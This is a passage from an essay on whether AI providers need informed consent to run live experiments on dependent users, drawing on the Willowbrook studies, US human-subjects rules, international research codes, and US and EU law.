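An offer to keep the current version means little if the provider soon withdraws that version, as people who relied on GPT-4o found. A clerk who declines a two-week test, and then gets the new version along with everyone else in the third week, has only delayed the change. Refusing an A/B test may let a user keep the current version, because the provider may decide not to replace it, but refusing a staged rollout only postpones the switch. Consent to a staged rollout can cover getting the new version early and having one's data compared, but it doesn't authorise the change, which would have happened anyway. A provider can also make the current version less useful, for instance by cutting its usage limits. The more it does so, the closer the user comes to having to choose between joining the experiment and losing the tool.

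People may also feel less free to refuse than they are, because they fear consequences that aren't real. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber whose gun turns out to be empty. Hilda could have refused safely but didn't know it, so she acted non-voluntarily. A clerk who wrongly believes that the boss will see a list of refusals is in a similar but milder position. Olsaretti accepts Colburn's point and asks whether every kind of belief should count. The worry is fair, since a provider can't know all its users' private fears, and if any fear could void consent, no consent would be safe to act on. It is sensible to hold the provider responsible for fears it caused or could easily have dispelled. A notice saying "some features may be affected if you decline" causes such a fear. In a sentence or two, the provider can instead state who will see the answer and what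 will happen if the user declines.

Kipnis separates two sources of this pressure. Juridic vulnerability comes from formal authority, as when soldiers answer to officers who may want them in the study. Deferential vulnerability is a habit of giving way to certain people, such as doctors or friends, even when they apply no pressure. The clerk may have both. After reviewing radiation experiments on US soldiers, a government committee recommended keeping officers out of recruitment sessions and having an ombudsman present. The equivalent for software would be to keep managers from making the request or seeing the replies. With companion chatbots, a user who feels guilty towards a character might agree to a test to avoid letting it down, so the request should come from the company, in its own name, and never from the companion.

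Third, people may not understand what they are agreeing to. Faden and Beauchamp ask for substantial understanding, which seems achievable because nobody has to follow the statistics. The clerk needs to know that summaries will be shorter for two weeks and may leave out something important, what the provider will record, and how to switch back.

Users are likely to assume that a new version is better, and an invitation to "try our latest model" hides that some test versions are worse. Patients make a similar mistake in early cancer trials, which mainly check whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Kipnis notes that most of them join hoping for a cure and go on hoping after being warned.

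### Agreeing to the terms and agreeing to the test

In most live experiments, the provider doesn't ask users for consent and relies on the terms of service instead. Kipnis distinguishes consent to a contract, which creates obligations such as a duty to pay a monthly fee, from consent as permission, which makes it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, such as borrowing their lawnmower or enrolling them in a study. Accepting the terms is plainly consent to a contract. Whether it also gives permission for an experiment depends on whether the user had any idea that they were giving it.

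Very few users probably read the terms they agree to. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part of it. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. The students had little at stake, and people may read more carefully before they entrust their work to a product. But the software shoppers were real customers, and they hardly read anything either. Both studies are older than ChatGPT. Large employers are a likely exception because they have lawyers to read contracts, but their clerks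 don't learn what the lawyers know.

A clause that one reader in a thousand opens can't show that users understood the arrangement or meant to enter it, and this is a bigger problem than broad wording. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could knowingly authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. In principle, then, a user who understood the arrangement and meant to enter it could give informed consent to any low-risk test a provider runs for a year. Many programmers know that software companies run A/B tests, but that isn't enough, because a person can expect something without having authorised it.

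A provider might argue instead that people consent by staying. In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume answered the political version of this argument, that anyone who goes on living under a government has tacitly consented to it. He asks whether a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave the country. Hume says we might as well claim that a man on a ship consents to the captain's authority by remaining on board, though he was carried there asleep and would drown if he left.

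The clerk's position is fairly similar to this passenger's, because the employer signed the contract for the service. The freelancer knowingly chose the product and could switch to another, though with some difficulty. That is closer to Hume's best example of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. But even that settler hasn't agreed to laws written later. Hume also thinks that implied consent exists only where a person believes the matter depends on their choice. Someone who has never heard of the experiment has no such belief, so the argument that staying implies consent fails for the hobbyist as well as the clerk.

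Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it so rare that government must have some other basis as well. A provider can take the same position about its tests, and argue that a small change to button colours needs nobody's permission because it can hardly hurt anyone. That may well be a good argument, but it depends on the risk being small, and someone has to check that before the test begins.

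## What protections do human-subjects rules give to dependent people?

Doctors who want to experiment on patients must usually have a committee check the risks first. That duty and many of the protections for dependent people owe a lot to scandals in American medicine. In one, at the Willowbrook State School in New York, parents had to decide about research when they badly needed something the research site controlled, a position similar to the clerk's.

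### The hepatitis ward at Willowbrook

Willowbrook, on Staten Island, was a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities. It was planned for 3,000 residents but eventually housed more than 6,000, and hepatitis, a liver infection, was widespread. From 1956, a team that the paediatrician Saul Krugman came to lead deliberately infected some newly admitted children with the local virus, hoping to learn how to control the disease. According to *Back to WHAT*, an article on research ethics, the studies included more than 700 children, and researchers fed the virus to almost 100 of them. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher included Willowbrook in a much-cited list of unethical studies. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Testing and Vulnerable Human Subjects* reprints his complaint that nothing was said about what parents had been told of the "appreciable hazards".

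Krugman (1986) still considered the studies ethical in *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*. He argued that nearly every child would have caught hepatitis anyway, and blood tests in the 1970s did find signs of past infection in more than 90% of residents. The disease was usually mild in young children, and the research ward kept them away from the dysentery and chest infections that spread through the other buildings. The team later used a careful consent process in which parents toured the ward in groups of six to eight, asked questions, could consult their own doctors, and answered about two weeks afterward.

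In late 1964, Willowbrook stopped general admissions because it was overcrowded. Its director, Jack Hammond, sent applicants a form letter telling them there was no room and their child would go on a waiting list. The hepatitis ward had its own space and kept admitting children. So the school sent the parents a second form letter, offering a few places there if they volunteered their child for the research. Some parents got it only about a week after the first.

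The theologian Paul Ramsey told this story in a 1970 book. A widely used reprint pairs it with *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971), which were sent to the medical journal The Lancet. Ramsey took the facts from an article that defended the studies and quoted Hammond, so both sides seem to accept that the letters to parents went out. Krugman's 1986 article doesn't mention them. Ramsey was a severe critic, but he granted that the timing was an accident and that the researchers seemed to have handled parental consent very well otherwise.

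Later accounts often make a broader claim. An article in The New York Review of Books describes the hepatitis programme as the only way many families could get a child admitted, while *Back to WHAT* says enrolment was "allegedly" a condition of admission. The letters support the claim for the period after general admissions closed, but not for the whole of the studies, which had begun eight years earlier.

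The British doctor M. H. Pappworth, one of those who wrote to The Lancet, called the parents' consent invalid because it involved an element of coercion. *Willowbrook study summary* (2023), a classroom handout from Exploring Bioethics, gives the opposing argument that a specialised facility may ethically require consent to research as part of admission. On Wertheimer and Miller's test, the answer depends on whether New York owed these children a place. Krugman's article reproduces a letter in which Governor Thomas Dewey accepted, after the Second World War, that "the state must take responsibility for the care of these children". If that was an obligation, the state was offering some families a place it already owed them in return for permission to infect their child.

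Even if it wasn't, few parents had an acceptable alternative, which is what matters on Olsaretti's account. Krugman reports that the director once wrote to about 5,000 parents asking whether they would discuss taking their child home. Only 24 replied, and two children went home.

The argument that infection was inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because gamma globulin, an injection of antibodies, gave temporary protection. The researchers had early evidence of this but still left some children without it for comparison. After every new patient began getting it routinely in September 1966, cases with jaundice fell by 80 to 85%. Ramsey notes that the staff had begun getting it earlier. The researchers also didn't know how much risk they were imposing. They thought they were dealing with one mild disease, but by 1967 they had found two, and the second was hepatitis B, which can become a lifelong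 infection (Cohen 2023, *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's history of such experiments).

In 1956 the executive faculty of the researchers' medical school, two state departments and a military medical board all approved Krugman's plan. But the faculty were the researchers' colleagues, and one of the departments was responsible for institutions like Willowbrook.

### Refusing without loss

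The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. They mostly bind research that the government funds or regulates, but their methods could work elsewhere. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government's continuously updated online text, contains the Common Rule and extra rules for prisoners and children. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) applies these rules and must approve the research before it starts. At least one member must come from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in the review.

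Researchers must ask for consent in circumstances that give people time to think and "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". They must also tell each person that taking part is voluntary, and that people who refuse or drop out will not lose any benefit "to which the subject is otherwise entitled". The IRB must check that subjects are chosen fairly, and must add safeguards when some are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, or people with economic or educational disadvantages. The list doesn't name employees or students, but "such as" means it isn't exhaustive, so the safeguards could cover them too.

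The fairness check would have raised the question of why the Willowbrook researchers studied children rather than staff. Krugman insisted that his team chose the school because hepatitis was already there. But nearly 1,000 adults worked at the school and could catch the virus too, and Ramsey found no sign that the researchers had asked any of them to volunteer.

The promise of no lost benefits covers only benefits that a person is already entitled to. A family on Willowbrook's 1964 waiting list had no place to lose, so a researcher could truthfully have promised that they would lose nothing by refusing. A provider whose terms allow it to withdraw any feature could make the same empty promise. An IRB could fix this by requiring the institution to settle what people will get before anyone mentions research. Willowbrook could have offered beds in the order of the waiting list and raised the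 hepatitis studies only after a child had a bed. An AI provider would settle a user's account, price and access to the current version before asking about the test.

The Common Rule also forbids consent forms that make people give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. Terms of service often limit the provider's liability, so a provider that put its request for consent in them would probably break this rule.

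### Rewards, risks and representation for prisoners

The rules for prisoners, Subpart C, exist because confinement may prevent a truly voluntary choice about taking part in research. They allow research in prisons only on certain topics, such as the effects of imprisonment, conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and treatments likely to help the people who take part.

The IRB must also compare any advantages of joining with ordinary life in the prison, including its food, medical care and chances to earn money. The advantages must not be so large that a prisoner can no longer weigh the risks against them. Where the food is bad and there is no paid work, a clean bed and a few dollars a day may be too much, even if they would tempt nobody outside. The difference between the reward and ordinary conditions also matters for AI users. The provider controls both the reward and the basic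 plan, so it can make an upgrade more tempting by making the basic plan worse.

The risks to prisoners must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept. An AI provider could apply this rule almost literally by describing a planned test to hobbyists who have other chatbots to use. If hardly any of them would join, the provider shouldn't run the test on clerks who depend on the service. The check isn't perfect, because a sentence missing from a summary may delay a hobbyist by a minute but get a clerk reprimanded. The hobbyists would therefore have to judge the test as if their own jobs depended on the service.

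Other conditions deal with the people who hold power over a prisoner. Prison authorities may not interfere arbitrarily in choosing subjects. Parole boards must ignore participation in the research, and prisoners must know this in advance. Most members of the IRB must have no other connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative with suitable experience. That member may know, for example, what a guard is likely to do with a list of prisoners who refused, which an outside scientist would miss. For experiments on a workplace assistant, the equivalent member would be someone who has to use the assistant because their employer chose it.

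### Parents, children and degrees of risk

Subpart D ties the protection of children to the amount of risk. It relies on the idea of minimal risk, meaning roughly the risk of ordinary daily life or a routine examination. An IRB can approve research on children in these cases:

- The risk is no more than minimal. Permission from one parent can be enough.
- The risk is greater, but the child may benefit directly. The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good for the child as the available alternatives. One parent can again be enough.
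- The risk is slightly more than minimal and the child won't benefit directly. The study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree.

Anything else needs the approval of the US health secretary, after advice from experts and a chance for the public to comment.

The researchers must normally get the child's assent too, if the child is able to give it. Assent is a child's active agreement to take part, and "mere failure to object" doesn't count. An IRB can let a study go ahead without assent when the study offers an important benefit that the child can't get elsewhere.

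At Willowbrook, the researchers would probably have claimed a direct benefit, because they expected infection to bring immunity. They would then have had to show that infecting a child was at least as good for the child as the alternatives, which would have been difficult because gamma globulin offered some protection without deliberate infection.

Parental permission protects a child only if the parents can refuse. At Willowbrook in 1964, a second parent's signature would have added little protection, because both parents needed the bed for their child. For some riskier studies on children who are wards of the state, Subpart D requires an advocate who has no tie to the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. Such an advocate could have told a Willowbrook family that the two letters should not have been sent together.

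Parental permission is hard to use with companion chatbots because providers often don't know which users are under 18, and some teenagers keep a chatbot secret from their parents. Sorting tests by risk is much easier because it doesn't require knowing anyone's age. Schools raise a different problem because the Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings if it is unlikely to harm students' learning. A classroom comparison of two AI tutors might well qualify, in which case the rule would not require consent.

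### Who may ask

People find it harder to refuse someone they depend on. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, therefore requires special caution when a potential participant depends on the researcher or may be consenting under duress. In those cases, a qualified person independent of the relationship must seek consent. The 2024 version extended this rule, which had applied only to physicians in the 2013 version, to other researchers.

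The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences' *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016) recommends in Guideline 9 that a neutral third party, such as a research nurse, obtain consent when patients depend on the doctor running the study. Sometimes the doctor knows best how to explain the research. In that case, the doctor must disclose the double role of doctor and researcher, stress the right to refuse, and promise that refusing won't affect the patient's care. The ethics committee must also consider whether the patient should sign the consent form in front of a neutral person.

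CIOMS Guideline 15 covers workers, students, soldiers and others in a hierarchy. It recognises that hope of favour or fear of retaliation may sway them, "whether justified or not", so it would protect a clerk who wrongly believes that the boss will see who refused. Researchers must explain in advance how they will prevent anyone from being conscripted into the study. Approval from an employer or school can give researchers access, but CIOMS still requires each person's own consent.

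The US military has a rule to address this concern, close to what the committee on radiation experiments recommended. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements*, supervisors and officers may not influence subordinates to take part in research. They also may not attend the sessions where researchers recruit those subordinates or ask for their consent. Superiors who want to take part in the research themselves can go to separate sessions. Commanders can block a study of their personnel, because researchers need the command's approval, but they can't volunteer a soldier for it.

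Copying this rule would cost the provider of a workplace assistant very little. It only has to leave employees' answers off the administrator's page.

Finding an independent person to seek users' consent is harder, because the provider both runs the account and wants the data. An outside organisation could ask users and send the provider only the names of those who agree. The provider then couldn't tell who had refused from who had never been asked. But this would be slow and expensive for a trial of response speed, so it makes sense only where a user has much to lose or is attached to the product.

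### An equal alternative for students

Psychology departments often give students course credit for taking part in experiments. The Common Rule doesn't mention course credit, but it bars penalties for refusing, so a student who declines should be able to earn the same credit another way. Universities usually offer a task such as a short essay about a research article. The task should take about as much time and effort as the study. If the experiment takes one hour and the essay takes five, the four extra hours of work are effectively a penalty for refusing.

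This is more demanding than a promise of no penalty, because someone has to compare the burdens of the two options. A lecturer whose class uses an assistant under test could accept the same assignment done with another tool and mark it the same way. The clerk's alternative would be the current version, with the same speed and usage limits.

### When nobody has to ask

Neutral recruiters and equal alternatives are useful only if somebody asks for consent. Providers usually run A/B tests without asking, so a provider that followed the Common Rule would need a waiver for most of them. An IRB may waive consent if it finds and records that:

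1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if it uses private information that identifies people, it couldn't practicably use the information in another form;
4. the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the subjects will get relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

These conditions leave a lot to judgement. In 2013 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, reported that IRBs struggled to decide whether and how to apply an earlier version of them.

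Microsoft's Copilot tests would probably count as minimal risk, since a programmer who gets worse suggestions for a week loses a little time. But the Common Rule compares a study's risk with what people "ordinarily" meet "in daily life", without specifying whose. That omission would have been a serious flaw at Willowbrook. Geoffrey Edsall, who defended Krugman in The Lancet, argued that the children apparently ran no greater risk than they were likely to run by nature. If daily life means life inside Willowbrook, infecting a child there might count as minimal risk.

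The rules for prisoners are stricter because they measure risk against the daily lives of healthy persons. CIOMS similarly uses an "average, normal, healthy individual" as its standard. For AI users, a provider that changes its model every few weeks could argue that unannounced changes are part of its customers' daily life, so an experiment adds no risk. The better comparison is with the life of someone who doesn't depend on that provider, because otherwise a company that treats its users worse would be allowed to do more to them without asking.

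Providers may also overstate how impracticable it is to ask for consent. A provider can invite people to join a test and randomly assign the volunteers to its arms. The comparison between arms will still be fair, although volunteers may react differently from other users. A service with millions of customers can usually find enough volunteers.

The argument for a waiver is stronger when knowing about the test would change how people behave. A programmer who knows that Claude Code may be leaving things out of its plans will probably check them more carefully, so the provider wouldn't learn how people normally treat a short plan. Even then, CIOMS asks researchers to look for a reduced form of consent before they seek a waiver. A provider could ask people to join a test without revealing exactly what it will vary. Afterwards it would explain what it varied and let them withdraw their data before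 anyone analysed the results.

CIOMS also allows a waiver only for research with important social value, a condition that the general US waiver lacks. An experiment on whether shorter plans let subscribers work longer within their limits might meet that condition, but an experiment to find the tone of voice that stops people from cancelling surely wouldn't.

A software company could easily meet the condition about informing people afterwards by sending one message to each account in the experiment, since it knows which accounts were in which arm. In the plan-mode test, users found out because a developer looked in the program file.

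The waiver conditions don't mention dependence. Once an IRB has waived consent, dependent users can't refuse, and their protection rests on the IRB's judgement of the risk and any safeguards it adds. A change that is trivial for a hobbyist may be dangerous for someone who uses a chatbot to get through panic attacks. The IRB would have to judge the test by its effect on the most dependent people likely to be in it, or exclude them.

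### What exclusion costs

Keeping people out of research can harm them, as prisoners excluded from early HIV drug trials complained. The makers of the first covid-19 vaccines left pregnant women out of their main trials in 2020, so doctors had to advise pregnant patients with almost no trial evidence. Children have often received medicines tested only in adults.

*Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* describes a man who entered a state psychiatric hospital at 17 and stayed for 57 years. Researchers excluded him for decades, but in 2003 he joined a study that successfully treated the low blood sodium that caused his seizures. He moved to a less restrictive unit, and staff stopped isolating and restraining him. This is only one case, and the extra attention may have helped him as much as the treatment did.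 Later he joined a genetic study, though it was unlikely to benefit him, because he was extremely bored and enjoyed the researchers' company. A committee might reasonably see undue influence in those reasons, but excluding him would also have deprived him of that company.

Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should weigh the harms of leaving vulnerable people out of research against the harms of including them. CIOMS goes further and requires health research to include children and adults who can't consent, unless there is a good scientific reason to leave them out. If a procedure offers them no benefit, researchers should normally try it first on people who can consent, and the risk to those who can't should be no more than minimal. Ramsey reports that in 1968 Krugman rejected trying vaccines on adult volunteers before children, arguing that a trial might be more hazardous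 for adults.

Excluding dependent people from experiments protects AI users even less than it protects patients. A doctor can decline to prescribe a drug that nobody has tested on pregnant women, but a software update normally reaches everyone, including the people the provider kept out of the test. If a provider tests shorter summaries only on hobbyists and then releases them to everyone, a clerk who uses the service to process insurance claims gets a version that nobody has tested on claims.

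A better order would be to start with the provider's own staff and users who are free to leave, then move to a small group of dependent users who have agreed and can quickly return to the old version, and leave general release for last. People who are dependent only at certain moments need a different approach. For patients with recurring seizures or alcohol binges, CIOMS recommends asking for consent in advance, while they can still decide. A provider could do the same for someone who uses a chatbot during panic attacks, and also respect a refusal made during an attack.

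The table shows which of these devices could work for an AI service.

| Device | Dependence it answers | Could it carry over to an AI service? |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of benefits for refusing (Common Rule) | Fear of losing something one needs | Yes, if the provider first fixes what users will keep |
| Limit on advantages (prisoner rules) | Poor conditions that make a reward hard to turn down | Partly. The provider also decides how poor the basic plan is |
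| Only risks that free volunteers would accept (prisoner rules) | Having no way out | Yes. The provider can ask users who are free to leave |
| Prisoner or representative on the IRB | Control by an institution | Yes, once a review body exists |
| Risk tiers, parental permission and assent (children's rules) | Immature judgement and reliance on parents | Risk tiers yes. Permission only where the provider knows a user's age |
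| Independent person seeks consent (Helsinki, CIOMS) | Deference to, or need of, the person asking | Partly. It suits tests where users have much to lose |
| Superiors stay out of recruitment (US military) | Fear of a boss | Yes, by hiding users' answers from managers |
| Equal alternative (students) | Need for a grade or credit | Yes, by keeping the current version or accepting another tool |
| Waiver of consent, with information afterwards | None | Yes for low-risk tests, judged by the most dependent users in them |

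## Does any law require consent to experiments on AI users?

Very few laws would require a provider to adopt these protections, though it could adopt most of them voluntarily. Experiments on AI users often fall outside both research law, which mostly applies to government-funded studies, and consumer law, which mostly deals with deception and injury. The European Union has gone furthest, with a consent rule for trials of high-risk AI systems, but that rule doesn't cover the tests that providers run most often.

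### Where the Common Rule stops

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover experiments that a company pays for itself. Medicine is the main exception, because the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of the drugs and medical devices it oversees, whoever pays. A company that tested a chatbot as a depression treatment to get it approved would probably need IRB review and informed consent. If it offered the same chatbot as an ordinary consumer product and tested how warm it should sound, it would need neither.

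The Common Rule can apply to a company's experiment when university researchers take part, but it doesn't always. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the number of emotional posts in the feeds of about 689,000 people to test whether this would alter the mood of their own posts. Two researchers linked to Cornell University worked on the study, and Cornell had promised to apply the Common Rule to its research on people. But Cornell's IRB regarded the experiment as Facebook's own and declined to review it.

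Even if funding didn't matter, the rule would miss many product tests because it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which roughly means knowledge useful beyond the case studied. Facebook's study easily fits this definition because it tested whether emotions spread between people online, and the results were published in a scientific journal. In its Copilot tests, Microsoft wanted to find out whether one model should replace three in a particular editor. That looks like product development, even though Microsoft later published an account that other companies can learn from.

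The definition of research depends on the purpose of a test, not the risk to the people in it. If two companies ran the same experiment, only the one hoping to publish a general finding would be doing research. A company that keeps its results secret is therefore less likely to meet the definition than one that shares them, which seems the wrong way round.

President Clinton and the committee that reviewed the radiation experiments both wanted to extend the rule to all research on people. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, because most of the newly covered studies would be low-risk and closer to surveys than to clinical trials. This objection is serious for software companies that run thousands of A/B tests at once, but weaker for the few tests that could hurt someone.

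### Maryland's wider law

Maryland removed the funding limit in 2002. Its statute requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations wouldn't otherwise apply (reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Relevant State Law Requirements*, 2025). The Maryland Attorney General (2002) told the governor that the extra rules for prisoners and children apply in the same way. The federal exemptions also apply, so a school could probably still compare two AI tutors without asking anyone. But researchers need a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt, and shouldn't just exempt their own studies.

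The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry used this statute against Facebook in 2014. They also complained about OkCupid, a dating site that had told some users they were more or less compatible with a match than its own formula suggested. Their argument has three steps:

1. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it.
2. Both companies did research on people.
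3. The federal rules require informed consent and IRB review, and the companies had neither.

In a ten-page letter to Maryland's attorney general, they accused the companies of a "blatant violation" of state law, MediaPost reported. Grimmelmann (2014), in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering*, said they did not want to stop companies from experimenting, and argued that the law already required consent and review.

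The second step is the weak one. A Facebook lawyer had repeatedly called the company's work "research", and Grimmelmann treated this as an admission. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) dismissed that as a "gotcha". Facebook said the law didn't cover it, or practically any company doing research to improve its services. Techdirt is right that the everyday word proves little. In *House Bill 917*, the Maryland General Assembly deliberately struck out its own definition and adopted the federal one. Under that definition, Grimmelmann and Henry have a good case against Facebook's published study and a much weaker one against the plan-mode test in Claude Code, which tested how long that product's plans should be.

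Even if Grimmelmann had won, users would mostly have gained an IRB review, because an IRB can waive consent when the risk is minimal. Enforcement is also weak. The attorney general may ask a court to prevent unlawful research, but a two-week test is often over before anyone notices it. The attorney general also can't bring such a case if a federal agency has decided that the matter doesn't deserve an investigation. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, the attorney general at the time, Doug Gansler, promised to review the professors' allegations. No court seems to have ruled on them.

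Where the research takes place also matters. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' fiscal note on the bill, *Human Subject Research* (2002), describes it as covering research on human subjects "in the State". A California provider may well have users in Maryland, but it would surely dispute that its experiment took place there.

### What the FTC can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It doesn't have to show that a company did research, so it avoids the problem Grimmelmann faced in Maryland.

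A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A provider that sold access to a fixed model and secretly gave some buyers a different one would be taking a big legal risk. The FTC would have a harder case against a provider that simply didn't mention experiments. It would have to argue that customers reasonably expected no experiments, or that they would have acted differently had they known. The first argument is difficult because so many people know that software companies run A/B tests, but the second is easier if the test made a paid tool noticeably worse.

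A practice meets the legal test for unfairness if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, customers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh it.

Experiments on dependent users easily meet the second part, because these users can't leave and nobody can avoid an experiment they don't know about. Most experiments would fail the first part. A slightly worse summary isn't a substantial injury, although a small harm to very many people can count as one. The FTC has also long held that emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which weakens the case for people attached to a companion chatbot, whose loss may be entirely emotional.

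A/B tests can serve as evidence of other wrongdoing. In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma, a credit-score company, of telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards that many of them were later refused. The company's own A/B tests had shown that the wording attracted more clicks. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. The FTC objected to the false claim, and would have done so even if the company had shown it to every customer without testing it.

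### The DETOUR Act

In December 2021, two Democratic and two Republican U.S. senators introduced the *DETOUR Act* (2021), a bill that would have made it illegal for a large online company to divide its users into groups for a "behavioral or psychological experiment" without each user's informed consent. The bill defined a large company as one that ran a service with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period.

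Accepting terms of service would not have counted as consent, because the bill excluded agreement to "a general contract or service agreement". Users would have needed a clear description and a free choice before the experiment began. Since the bill required consent from "each user involved", an employer couldn't have consented on the clerk's behalf. If a company found that it had obtained consent improperly and couldn't fix this within two business days, it would have had to delete the data, or end the experiment if deletion wasn't possible.

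The company would also have had to tell affected users the general purpose of its experiments at least every 90 days, and to publish any experiment meant to increase engagement or sales. It would have had to set up a review board with power to approve, change or reject experiments, and register the board with the FTC. The registration would have included the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, and a description of how the board could veto a study. The FTC would have enforced these requirements as it enforces its own trade rules, which can mean fines for a first offence.

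The bill defined an experiment very broadly, to include any study of people's "overt or observable actions", and accepting a code suggestion is an observable action. It required regulators to protect trivial changes in layout or wording, but this exception was part of the definition of designs that undermine users' choices, and it's unclear whether it also applied to the consent rule. Read literally, the bill would have required a company with thousands of A/B tests to get consent for nearly all of them.

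The senators' 2023 version, which is in AGORA's copy of the *DETOUR Act* (2023), is much narrower.

| | 2021 bill | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments covered | Any study of users' behaviour, or of mental states inferred from it | Only studies with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions |
| Whose consent counts | Anyone's except a child's | Anyone's except a child's or a teenager's (up to 16) |
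| Changing one's mind | No specific process | The company must let users opt out later |
| Disclosure | Every 90 days | Every 90 days, for the narrower set of studies |
| Review board | Reviews every behavioural experiment | Reviews the narrower set, and writes design rules for the company |
| Size threshold | More than 100 million users | More than 100 million users |

The change would have made the law far easier to obey, and would still have covered the Facebook study. But it would have left out nearly every live experiment on a work tool. The plan-mode test, for example, was designed to change how quickly people used up their allowance, not how they felt. The word "designed" would also have excluded some experiments on companion chatbots. A provider testing a cheaper model might make thousands of companions colder without intending to, and the bill wouldn't have applied.

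The 2023 bill would have barred large companies from running the experiments it covered on a 15-year-old, because it didn't recognize a teenager's consent and made no provision for a parent's.

Both versions would have missed smaller services such as Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, though ChatGPT is far above the threshold. Dependence has little to do with the size of a service, and someone with a companion on a small app may have fewer substitutes than a ChatGPT user. The threshold makes more sense as a way to spare small firms the cost of a review board than as a guide to who needs protection.

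AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, lists the 2023 bill as defunct, and Congress hasn't enacted a successor. The chatbot bills that advanced in Congress in 2026 have other aims. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists three, including the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, and records duties such as disclosure and parental controls.

### State chatbot laws

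JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026. Most of it deals with emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the laws have special provisions for minors.

None of these laws seems to require consent to experiments. Gluck and Fryc sort the laws' provisions into more than a dozen types, such as reminders that the chatbot isn't human, age checks and limits on advertising, but none of the types is about experiments on users. The tracker's compilers can overlook a sentence in a statute, but it would be surprising if they had missed rules on A/B tests from 16 legislatures. One type, "testing requirements", obliges the provider to check the chatbot's safety before or after release. This could lead to more live experiments, since a provider may want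 to compare safeguards on real users.

The laws do limit what a provider can test. Several restrict designs that encourage emotional attachment or discourage people from logging off. Where such a law applies, a provider can't test a companion that pleads with users to stay, even if the users consent.

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that requires consent. It calls some uses of AI high-risk, including many in hiring, education, credit and policing, and will require providers of such systems to show that they meet safety standards before selling them. Providers may want to try an unfinished system on real people first. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets them do so outside a laboratory if they meet a list of conditions:

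- The provider writes a test plan and sends it to the national regulator. If the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out.
- The provider registers the test in an EU database and gets an identification number for it. Tests in policing and border control go in a section the public can't see.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six after notifying the regulator and explaining why.
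- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability get appropriate protection.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it is possible to effectively reverse and disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- Participants give informed consent beforehand. There is an exception for police tests that asking would make impossible, which must not harm the people involved.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act sets out what participants must be told before they agree, including the test's purpose and duration, any inconvenience, how to have the system's decisions reversed, and whom to contact. They must also be told that they can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason and "without any resulting detriment". They get a dated copy of their consent, and if they withdraw, they can demand that the provider permanently delete their personal data.

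These rules would have helped the Willowbrook parents and would help the clerk. Under the Common Rule, people who refuse can't be penalized or lose benefits they are already entitled to. The Act's phrase "without any resulting detriment" seems to go further, because it doesn't depend on what the person was entitled to. An employer that cancelled a clerk's access to the old software after a refusal would impose a detriment even if the contract allowed it. But a clerk who is vulnerable only because they need the job doesn't count as vulnerable under the Act, because Article 60 mentions only age and disability.

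The condition on reversing outputs suits systems that make decisions. For example, an employer can reconsider a rejected job application. If the article covered companion chatbots, their providers could hardly meet this condition, because a conversation that has upset someone cannot be reversed.

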